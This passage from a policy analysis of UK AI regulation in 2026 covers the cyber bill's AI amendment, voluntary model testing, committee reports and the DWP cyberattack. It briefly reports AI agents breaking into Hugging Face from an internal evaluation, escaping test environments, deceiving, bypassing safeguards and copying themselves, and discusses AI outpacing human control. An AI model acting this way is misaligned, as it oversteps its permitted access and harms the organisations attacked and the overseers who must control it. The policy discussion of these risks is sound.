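Most of the other measures concerned the government's own defences. Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 of what the Cabinet Office called "potential" vulnerabilities, in 548 code repositories (collections of a program's source files) belonging to 18 departments. The count is a poor measure of how much safer the departments became, because one serious flaw can matter more than a hundred trivial ones. Still, the pilots made practical use of the advantage that defenders have while the best models remain closed, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme.

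The government also began planning for serious incidents caused by AI agents. The NCSC, the culture department and the institute would work out how officials should investigate and contain an incident and help the people affected. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Narayan promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders check developers' claims about their systems. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance and reporting to the Prime Minister would oversee the wider programme.

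Narayan reported that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government so that the institute could "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks had included a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. The institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All this diplomacy was needed even though Sunak had announced three years earlier that the companies had agreed to testing.

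Narayan promised that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The companies had promised much the same at Seoul, but no law required them to withhold such a system. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the new pledges went far enough.

### The amendment of 19 October

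Ministers tabled their AI amendment a week later. Telecompaper reported that it was intended to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, and that regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the clause much more broadly, as giving the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. On this reading, ministers could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply, wherever in the world they were based.

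The two descriptions are compatible. To find out why an agent damaged a power station's systems, an investigator may need the agent's records, a copy of the model to rerun and some knowledge of how the developer trained it. When the institute's researchers investigated Mythos 5, they did not have enough detail about how Anthropic had trained it, and a legal power to demand that information would have helped.

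The same power could extend well beyond investigating incidents. If it lets ministers require tests before an incident happens, it gives them the start of a compulsory testing system, at least for the companies the clause covers. How far they go will depend on the regulations.

Smith explained that an AI developer could come within the Bill's scope as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith thought this could also happen if the company had built its system on an open-weight model.

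The second possibility is harder to reconcile with the Bill as introduced, which applied only to companies that supplied a regulated organisation directly. If an energy company pays Anthropic for access to Claude, Anthropic is a direct supplier. If it buys a scheduling tool from a software firm that uses Claude, the software firm is the direct supplier and Anthropic is one step further away. If it downloads GLM-5.2 from a website, it may have no dealings with Zhipu AI. Either the new clause covers companies further along the supply chain than the original rules did, or regulators would have to interpret "supply" broadly.

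The 2018 Regulations already require some foreign digital service providers with British customers to appoint a representative in the UK, so applying British rules to foreign companies is less unusual than Smith's article might suggest. Enforcement would depend on how much business a company has in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff and customers in London, so they would find it hard to ignore a fine or an order. A developer that publishes its weights from Beijing and has no British business would have little to lose, and a regulator's best option would probably be to press the British company using the model.

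According to Telecompaper, the government also proposed limiting international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the limits applied to AI incidents, British officials could warn the United States about a fault in an American model but would need another arrangement to warn Japan or South Korea, both of which joined the Bletchley testing agreement.

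Much of the practical effect depends on secondary legislation. The regulations will have to specify how much an essential service must rely on a model before its developer has duties, what the tests should involve, and whether the institute or a sector regulator such as Ofgem should run them.

Near misses are especially hard to define. Suppose an AI agent at a water company proposes a dangerous change to the chemical dosing and an engineer rejects it. If every such event is reportable, regulators will get thousands of reports about mistakes agents made under supervision. If only events that nearly cause a disaster are reportable, companies will judge for themselves how close they came, and they will have an incentive to understate it.

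### Where the Bill stands

The Bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made changes of its own, which the Lords were due to consider on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. The rest of the text is settled. The government has promised to review whether the regime should cover government services.

Royal Assent could follow soon after the Houses agree, but many of the duties would have to wait for the regulations.

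### An agent causes a power cut

Suppose the Bill is fully in force and a large electricity network company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs and switch off equipment while engineers work on it. At 10am on a Monday, the agent switches off the wrong substation, and 200,000 homes lose power. Nobody has hacked the company, and the agent has permission to operate the switches.

The company has duties because it provides an essential service. If it realises at 11am on Monday what the agent has done, it must notify its regulator by 11am on Tuesday and send a fuller report by 11am on Thursday. It must tell the NCSC at the same time. A lawyer might argue that this was an ordinary operating mistake rather than a cyber incident, which is roughly the gap that PauseAI UK identified. But Narayan said in February that the Bill does not single out particular risk factors. A company that had just cut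 off 200,000 homes would also be unwise to rely on the argument.

The regulator can then examine whether the company took proper precautions. It might ask why the agent could switch off a substation without an engineer's approval. It can fine the company if the precautions were inadequate, but a company that had managed the risk well could suffer a power cut without breaking the law.

Without the AI clause, the developer would have no duties unless a regulator had designated it as a critical supplier before that Monday or it was regulated for another reason, such as running a cloud service. If the clause and the necessary regulations were already in force, and if Smith's reading is right, the government could inspect the developer, test the model and require the developer to run its own tests. A developer that refused could face sanctions.

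This would be a change from the 2018 Regulations. The developer can retrain Claude and find out why it ignored an instruction, but an operator cannot. If ten other electricity companies use the same model, they all need to know the cause too.

Suppose instead that an engineer notices the command and cancels it a few seconds before it takes effect. No homes lose power and nobody has broken into the system, so the company may have nothing to report under the original rules. This is the kind of near miss that Narayan wanted to capture in October. It may be more useful to investigators than the power cut, because they get the same evidence about the model with almost no harm to the public.

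### A skilled hacker with no essential customers

In the second case, a company releases a model that can take over a network as well defended as Zero Energy. It sells the model to programmers and students. No energy company, hospital or data centre uses it.

The Bill gives this developer no duties. The developer does not have to test the model, show it to the institute, report the results or limit who can use it. The institute can ask to test the model, but the developer can refuse.

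A month later, a criminal uses the model to break into a water company. The water company must report the attack within 24 hours, and the Computer Misuse Act applies to the criminal. But the developer still isn't a supplier to the water company. The critical-supplier route covers models that a service depends on, and the water company does not depend on a model used to attack it. This route would not give ministers the power to examine the model, even though it had been used to harm an essential service.

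A duty to test before release would be most valuable if the model were open-weight, and the Bill misses that case too.

One could object that the case is artificial, because frontier models are general-purpose and almost any successful one will eventually be used by an energy company. A regulator could then designate the developer and perhaps require tests that covered hacking as well. This might bring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which together develop most frontier models, under the bill.

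The model must also be so important to a customer, such as an energy company, that its failure would seriously disrupt the customer's service. If staff at a water company use a model to draft letters, the water would keep flowing if it failed. A model usually becomes important enough months after release, once companies have built it into their systems, but a criminal could use it from the first day.

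The Hugging Face break-in is close to this second case. OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal evaluation, so the company was not supplying them to anybody. Under a regime based on customers, regulators would have had little power over OpenAI for what its agents did, unless they had already designated the company because an essential service relied on one of its other models. Even then, the regulations would have to cover internal tests.

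The clause would give ministers the power to create a statutory cyber trigger for some developers. The trigger could be based on harm, or the risk of harm, to essential services rather than on a model's capability. It would apply when a service relies on the model, perhaps combined with an incident. Developers would then have to allow inspection and carry out tests, or face sanctions. Until ministers make the regulations, developers have nothing specific to comply with under the clause.

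The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee seems to have taken a similar view of the amendment's limits. On 18 November, a month after ministers tabled it, the committee's list of gaps in British AI policy still included the lack of statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting, and powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Those last powers were much of what the peers had asked for in September.

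### The objections

Smith mainly objected that ministers had added a major power at the last substantive stage for amendments. On Saturday 24 October, Smith wrote that Monday 26 October would probably be the only real chance for either House to examine it. The two Houses had spent most of a year on the rest of the Bill. MPs began going through the Bill line by line on 5 February, before the clause existed, and eight speakers made 72 contributions that morning, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026).

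Smith was a little too pessimistic, since the Bill returned to the Commons on 24 November. But MPs usually have a few hours to debate all the Lords amendments to a bill, and no committee hears witnesses first. The complaint about lateness is fair, because the government had known since at least the summer that agents were attacking real organisations, and Narayan had spoken to MPs about the risk on 7 September.

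The government responded that it would consult. On 12 October Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators. The amendment appeared seven days later, which left very little time for anyone to influence the text. The later consultation with industry should be more useful, because it will deal with actual duties. It won't fully replace debate in Parliament, though, because MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject regulations, and they very rarely reject them.

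Other parts of the Bill had already drawn objections to the discretion they would give ministers. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones challenged a power that would let the Secretary of State use regulations to change the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for codes of practice. His amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee*, responded to a recommendation by the Lords committee that examines powers delegated to ministers.

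Narayan gave the speed of AI progress as the reason for looking at the regime again. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the tests and technical thresholds to regulations. If Parliament had written The Last Ones into law in February 2026, the test would have been out of date by the autumn. But it does not justify leaving ministers to decide how far the powers extend or which developers must submit to them, because those are questions of principle and the answers would not go out of date in six months.

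Smith also worried that regulation would delay Britain's access to the best models, which its cyber defenders increasingly rely on. A few days before the article appeared, somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate about 70% of websites use. Smith cited GovAI research that found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

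Even a few weeks' delay could matter when attackers are using similar tools. But Britain had no law on frontier AI when developers held back those releases, so the 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial priorities. The gap between Britain and the EU is some evidence that heavier regulation brings more delay, although the EU differs in other ways, such as having more languages.

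The delay caused by the clause would depend on how ministers used it. A developer can answer questions about an incident while its model stays on sale. But if it had to complete government tests before an electricity company could use a new version, British companies might well wait longer than American ones, and some of the flaws they wanted the model to find would stay unfixed in the meantime.

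## Autumn 2026: the argument over whether voluntary testing is enough

For 17 days in September and October 2026, the institute could not count on seeing the newest American models before their release. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The companies were free to agree because no British law required them to share anything.

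MPs were already asking ministers whether voluntary testing was enough. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the business committee) concluded that it was not.

### The White House request

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that the reports marked the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on governments to "pace the frontier". Amodei could want governments to oversee frontier AI and still withhold a particular model from one of them.

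Trust in the testers did not help much here, though defenders of voluntary access often argue that it is why companies cooperate. There is no sign that the institute had done anything to lose that trust, and it regained access after the weeks of diplomacy that Narayan described to MPs in October.

A British law might not have prevented the interruption either, because a statutory right of access works much better against a reluctant company than against that company's home government. A company legally required to submit its models could have cited that duty to refuse a request from Washington. But if the White House had issued an order, an American company would probably have obeyed it and delayed its British launch until it could satisfy both governments.

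### The minister's position in September

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, wrote to Narayan about the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. In her letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

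Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. In a reply a week later, Narayan (2026) denied sending Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before. He enclosed an article he had published in The Times as a statement of the government's approach. He said the government would keep examining how its institutions and rules needed to respond, strengthen resilience across government and keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He mentioned no bill, date or threshold in the letter.

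He was blunter at the Labour Party conference. "The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient," he told Fortune, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. Fortune had asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan said such worries deserved to be taken seriously, but he thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to conclude that AI would cause extinction. He was more concerned about present risks, such as cyber attacks, biochemical weapons and models that go beyond what people ask of them.

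The minister responsible for the institute therefore agreed with its critics that testing was not enough. Onwurah had asked about duties on developers, but the minister's remedy was for countries to "harden" their defences, which puts the work on the people who might be attacked. Hardening is sensible whatever the law requires of developers, because criminals will eventually get capable open-weight models. However, it does not help the institute see a model before release.

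Narayan also wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to bring countries together on AI. The White House had reportedly warned members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules.

### The human rights committee's proposal

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, published its own call for legislation. Its chair was Alex Sobel, the MP who had proposed letting ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain.

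The committee made 20 recommendations and gave ministers two months to respond (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). One recommendation would place due diligence duties on AI developers as well as the organisations that use their systems. Roughly, a developer would have to look for the harms its system was likely to cause and act on what it found. Another would ban emotion inference, in which software guesses what people feel.

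The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and whether people harmed by an AI system could get a remedy, rather than with hacking. A law along these lines would cover a recruitment tool that rejects women as well as a model that can take over a company network. It would apply to a developer even before an energy company depended on its model, whereas the AI clause in the cyber bill may not. But a general duty of due diligence would apply at any level of hacking ability, so it isn't a statutory cyber trigger. To make it one, somebody would have to specify what extra steps a developer must take once its model can hack well.

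### The hearing of 13 October

The business committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence and published some of its likely questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require such testing. Others were whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and what would stop competition from causing a race to the bottom.

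The committee's listing for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows three panels in one afternoon, an hour apart. The first had four independent witnesses, including former laboratory staff, and the second had a policy executive or senior director from each of the four companies. Henry de Zoete represented the institute on the third, alongside senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department.

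Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, said that risk tolerance across the industry was "catastrophically high". He told MPs that he had felt pressure to "mince my words" in public and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous". Adler left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture might have changed since.

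This is limited evidence about how companies behaved in 2026, and neither point was specifically about hacking. It is more relevant to what outsiders can find out. Testing a model in a cyber range doesn't show the institute what the company's own researchers expect the next model to do. If a company can suppress an uncomfortable forecast, access to the model alone gives the government incomplete information.

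The committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies straight away and asked how they worked with the institute. Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that there was "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". Byrne wanted new rules, so this is not a neutral summary. But if the companies did disagree about what the rules should be, it would be hard to carry out Peter Kyle's 2024 proposal to write their existing promises into law unchanged.

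Byrne also reported an "admission from senior officials" that the government had not decided how or when it would act. Narayan had promised a day earlier to legislate wherever necessary, and six days later the government tabled its AI clause. The officials may not have wanted to reveal an announcement that was not theirs to make. They may also have been accurate, because the clause left most of the difficult decisions to later regulations.

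### The business committee's report

The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it eight days later as the first of a series. The committee had seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee presented regulation partly as a way to help the economy. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. The bottom of that range would give about £12 billion. The committee argued that Britain would get these benefits only if people trusted AI, and that agents breaking out of test environments had damaged that trust.

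Narayan had similarly argued to MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that Britain could capture the opportunity only if people trusted AI and adopted it. The argument is reasonable but easy to overstate. A firm choosing an accounting assistant probably cares more about whether it gets the sums right than about who tested its ability to hack.

The report lists ten gaps in the British framework. Five relate most directly to cyber risk, and the committee wanted the government to fill each one.

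The committee wanted the government to define which harms it considers intolerable and how much risk of them it would accept. The government has never done this, so each company sets its own threshold, if it sets one at all. Rough points out that people still disagree about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are, so experts cannot settle by themselves how much risk is acceptable. The committee thought such decisions must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

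Turning a political decision into a test score would be difficult. Suppose ministers decided that no model should add more than one percentage point to the annual chance of a cyber attack costing over £1 billion. If criminals made 20 serious attempts a year with the model, and each had a 0.1% chance of success, the model would add about two percentage points and fail. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance, it would add about 0.2 points and pass. Testing on a cyber range cannot distinguish these two cases, because the added risk depends on how many criminals get past the safeguards and how well their targets defend themselves. A threshold based on capability would be cruder but much easier to apply.

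The committee wanted statutory powers of access to models to replace the reliance on developers' goodwill. Access alone would achieve very little if a developer could hand over a heavily restricted version the night before launch, so the law would also have to give the institute enough time for testing and a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

**Incident reporting.** No British law requires a frontier developer, as a developer, to report that its agents have broken into somebody else's systems. The committee wanted mandatory reporting. In its September questions, it gave examples of incidents that included deception, bypassed safeguards, models copying themselves without permission and signs that human control was failing.

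These categories would cover a case like Hugging Face even though OpenAI was not supplying the agents to any customer. But some of them would need a minimum severity. Testers set out to provoke deception and get round safeguards, so a developer that tests thoroughly will see both constantly. If developers had to report every instance, a careful company would look worse than one that hardly tested, and officials could miss the important reports.

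Developers still decide whether to release their models. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company assess a model differently, as the institute and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

The committee said the missing powers were those to "restrict or halt deployment". Restricting deployment would often be more useful, because a regulator could limit a model to vetted security teams, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Halting deployment would keep the model from those defenders too. Neither power would do much about copies running abroad, though a restriction on British sales would still matter to a company with many British customers.

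Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so any safeguards have to be in place beforehand. The committee wanted stronger safeguards. It was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap and easy to adopt and could become widely embedded in the British economy.

This is the gap British law is least able to fill, because Parliament cannot easily compel a company in Beijing. Parliament could restrict which models British businesses run on their own computers, which would protect them from a faulty model but would not deter a criminal who had already downloaded it. The committee was also seeking evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, to be agreed in 2027 during Britain's G20 presidency. The convention would make little difference here unless China joined.

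The remaining gaps were independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, liability, and whistleblower protection. Controls on internal use are also relevant to hacking, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an internal evaluation.

The committee thought that no single law would deal with all this. It suggested five approaches that might be needed together:

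- targeted laws on known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights
- making it a crime to misuse models for harm
- international cooperation, including the convention

The fourth would add least to the law on hacking, since the Computer Misuse Act already covers a criminal who breaks into a network with an AI model's help. The duty to prevent harm would be the largest change. It would cover dangers nobody had thought to list, but a developer might not know until after an incident whether a court or regulator would consider its precautions adequate.

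### The case for voluntary access

Critics of the voluntary system sometimes understate what it has achieved. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who worry about the system's future, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. The institute has also attracted technical staff despite paying less than private companies. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that it was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief. That engagement does not guarantee early access to every model, but a new regulator would take years to build comparable relationships.

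The speed of AI progress is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of statute, since better models soon make them outdated. It is a much weaker objection to a legal right of access to the models, because Parliament could require developers to submit them and let the institute choose the tests.

A stronger argument for voluntary testing is that developers may cooperate less when the law compels them. A law can force a developer to hand over a model, but it can't easily force the developer's engineers to mention a weakness they suspect or help the testers get the best performance from an agent. If the company expects the results to lead to a fine, its lawyers may tell the engineers to answer only the questions they are asked.

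In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, raised the further difficulty that safety standards and the scientific understanding of risk were still "nascent". It thought a regulator for frontier AI might eventually be needed, but described a debate about whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill. One option was to give ministers interim powers. The institute also wanted a clear timetable for any later bill. The government never provided a timetable for the bill it promised in 2024.

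Jurisdiction is another problem. Britain can offer foreign developers only one large national market, and a company that disliked a British law could launch elsewhere first.

### Would legal duties delay new models?

According to the best available figures, which Smith cited from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States.

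If regulation explains the whole difference, and Britain adopted rules with the same effect as the EU's, developers would delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. That would be a real drawback, but far short of a general withdrawal from the British market.

The effect could be larger. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, so companies have a stronger incentive to accept its rules than Britain's. The percentages also count a minor update and a major new model equally, and they combine short delays with decisions never to launch. Losing one model as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws could do more damage to British defence than waiting for several ordinary chatbots.

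The EU's rules, however, cover much more than giving a testing body access to models. A narrow British duty to share models before release would mostly formalise what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do when they cooperate. It would add the most work for companies that do not cooperate, which are the companies a law is meant to reach. The study gives some reason to avoid copying the whole European regime, but it is weak evidence against this narrower duty.

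### The case for law

The voluntary system is least reliable when the government most needs it. A developer has little reason to refuse a test of an unremarkable model, but it has more to lose if the model might alarm the public or if it is racing a competitor to launch. The institute could therefore get access to most models and still miss the most important one.

Voluntary testing also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, as the government recognised in 2023. Making testing compulsory would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies that want to sell in Britain.

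According to Computer Weekly, the Commons technology committee was already concerned before the 2024 election about reports that the institute could not get some models before release. Its chair at the time, the Conservative Greg Clark, supported working through existing regulators but said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if those regulators lacked the powers they needed. He also worried that regulators could not match the money available to large developers, which is still a good reason to expect that new powers would accomplish little without staff to use them.

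By December 2026 the current chair of that committee was calling for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects internet traffic, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). Such a threat would be hard to manage through an essential services regime, because a model that could break widely used encryption would endanger almost everyone who uses the internet.

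### Can the tester also be the regulator?

Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. It depends on the companies for models, technical help and, in practice, much of its influence. They might share less if it could fine them, but without that power it may hesitate to embarrass them. That may be why its 2025 trends report left out model names.

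The business committee called for legal powers, but it also wanted to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation behind the institute's work. One way to do both would be to create a separate regulator to decide whether developers had met their duties, while the institute remained a centre of expertise.

Parliament could give the institute a legal right to examine models without giving it any power to punish their developers. There is a useful precedent in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch establishes why an aircraft crashed without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. The law gives the investigators access to the wreckage, so they don't rely on an airline's goodwill.

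Separation would be harder to maintain with AI. A regulator would need evidence of what a model could do, and the institute would usually have the best evidence in the country. Companies would soon realise that whatever they showed one body might reach the other. The law could limit this by having the regulator automatically receive the results of required tests but not those of voluntary research. It would need an exception for immediate danger, and companies would have good reason to argue over how wide that exception was.

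A second body might also compete with the institute for a small group of specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against overstretching the institute's technical staff, its "most critical asset". It would be wasteful for a regulator to hire half of those staff and then spend a year rebuilding Zero Energy.

They proposed broadening the institute's work as a different way to make it less dependent on early access. It could help British firms become trusted evaluators of AI systems and set requirements for those checking models used in critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service could then certify the firms. This might give a water company better advice on which model to buy, but it would not help much with a model that nobody had submitted for testing. A private evaluator paid by a developer also has its own commercial reasons not to upset the client.

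They also suggested that the institute work on large research projects with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. That could make the institute's independence a more pressing question. In her September letter, Onwurah had objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, intended to keep the post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford did not run the institute, and a separate regulator would not by itself prevent such conflicts. The regulator would also need rules on outside jobs and enough money to avoid borrowing experts from the companies it regulated.

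## November 2026: the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the Prime Minister's response

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it highly likely, meaning a chance of 80–90%, that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to prevent this kind of attack, was then in its last weeks in Parliament. Just over three weeks after the forecast, someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's pensions and benefits. The Prime Minister told MPs that AI tools had helped the attackers.

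### The warning and its grounds

The new forecast is compatible with the NCSC's May 2025 view that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. It could come true without full automation, since a gang could write its malware with a model and do everything else by hand.

The NCSC's main argument was that AI makes old software flaws more dangerous. Many organisations run software with known weaknesses they have never fixed, and they have mostly avoided harm because finding and exploiting each one took a skilled person's time. With AI, that work takes far less skilled time. In the press release *Cyber chief*, the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Richard Horne, its chief executive, said AI would let attackers find and exploit long-tolerated flaws "at a scale that was once unimaginable", as Pylas (2026) reported in *UK's biggest-spending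 government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*.

The NCSC also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and judged that China very probably intended to do so. One of its case studies was an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power. Constantin does not report that AI played any part in the attack, so the case is better evidence of hostile states' willingness to attack infrastructure than of their ability to do so with AI.

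The agency's figures for the year to August 2026 give some idea of the starting point. It received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways:

- exploiting a public-facing application
- phishing
- misusing a valid account
- exploiting a remote-access service

These figures support the advice to fix the basics first. They are weaker evidence about 2028, because attackers who can get in through an unpatched server have no reason to try anything cleverer.

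Horne had already given the 2028 date in June, when he warned that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale (Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026)). The date was unchanged in November, although OpenAI had since released a much more capable hacking model.

### What happened to the department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the highest-spending department in the British government, detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November. Early the next morning it announced that it had found a "cyber incident" and had taken down some online services as a precaution (Department for Work and Pensions, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, 2026). It was investigating with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. On Saturday it confirmed that somebody had deliberately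 tried to get into its systems.

Most of the disruption came from the shutdown itself. The department closed its portals for the state pension, Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) and Universal Credit (the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work). This cut off 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants from the online journals they use to deal with the department, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

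The department said it would keep making its roughly 2.5 million daily payments, but some claimants reported missed or late payments, and 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines (Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026)). Self-employed claimants must report their earnings every month before the department can work out what to pay them. With the website down, they had to go to a jobcentre or wait for a call from a case manager, a minister explained in a written answer (UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)).

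Universal Credit's website was working again by 2 December, after six days, but the pension and disability portals were still offline (AIAIAI.FYI, *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack*, 2026). According to Peters's *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (2026), the department was still warning a day later that access might be intermittent. It promised that nobody would lose money because of something they could not do while the site was down.

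### How good is the evidence that AI was involved?

In an answer on 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack using AI tools. He then went slightly further in the same answer, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" (Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street was more cautious that day and said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI had been used. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools. He would not name an attacker and said that attribution would take time (Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*).

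Speed alone is fairly weak evidence, because the automatic scanning tools that hackers have used for decades also work much faster than a person. It would be stronger evidence if the intruder had read an unfamiliar error message, rewritten its code and tried again within seconds, hundreds of times. Ministers may have meant this by the "nature" of the attack, but they have not described it.

| Question | Position in early December |
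|---|---|
| Was the attack deliberate? | Yes, the department confirmed it |
| Did the attackers use AI? | Ministers believe so, mainly because of the attack's speed and nature |
| Did AI help human hackers, or did an agent carry out the attack? | The government has not said |
| Which model did they use? | The government has not named one |
| Who was responsible? | The government has named no suspect |
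| Did they steal personal data? | The government has no evidence of it, though some affected systems held such data |
| Was it ransomware? | The government does not think so |

The NCSC's forecast was specifically about ransomware, so the attack does not fulfil it, though it is consistent with the agency's broader worry about AI.

Some of the missing answers may be in a developer's records. Anthropic could see what Chinese state-sponsored hackers had typed into Claude, and in 2025 it chose to publish a detailed account of how they had used it. If the DWP attackers used a commercial model, its developer may be able to do the same, but if they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer will have records. No British law requires a developer to search its records after an attack like this or to tell the government what it finds.

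### The letter from the institute's directors

Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and had come to discuss more than the DWP. The day before, he had received a letter from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute. At his request, the institute published it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). He read two passages aloud in response to a question from the MP Liam Byrne, who reproduced them in a transcript (Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

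In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. At the extreme, AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which they called recursive self-improvement.

The second passage was their conclusion that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it and serious harm could follow, though they stressed how unsure they were. They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

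The same article attributes to the institute the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript shows that Burnham said this himself, between the two quotations. The directors may well agree with him, but the passages he read out are more cautiously worded.

They did give him some evidence. Anthropic reports that in August its models led 26% of its research work while a human watched. That is a large share of work that people did almost entirely by themselves a few years ago, but it is still some way short of a laboratory that needs no people.

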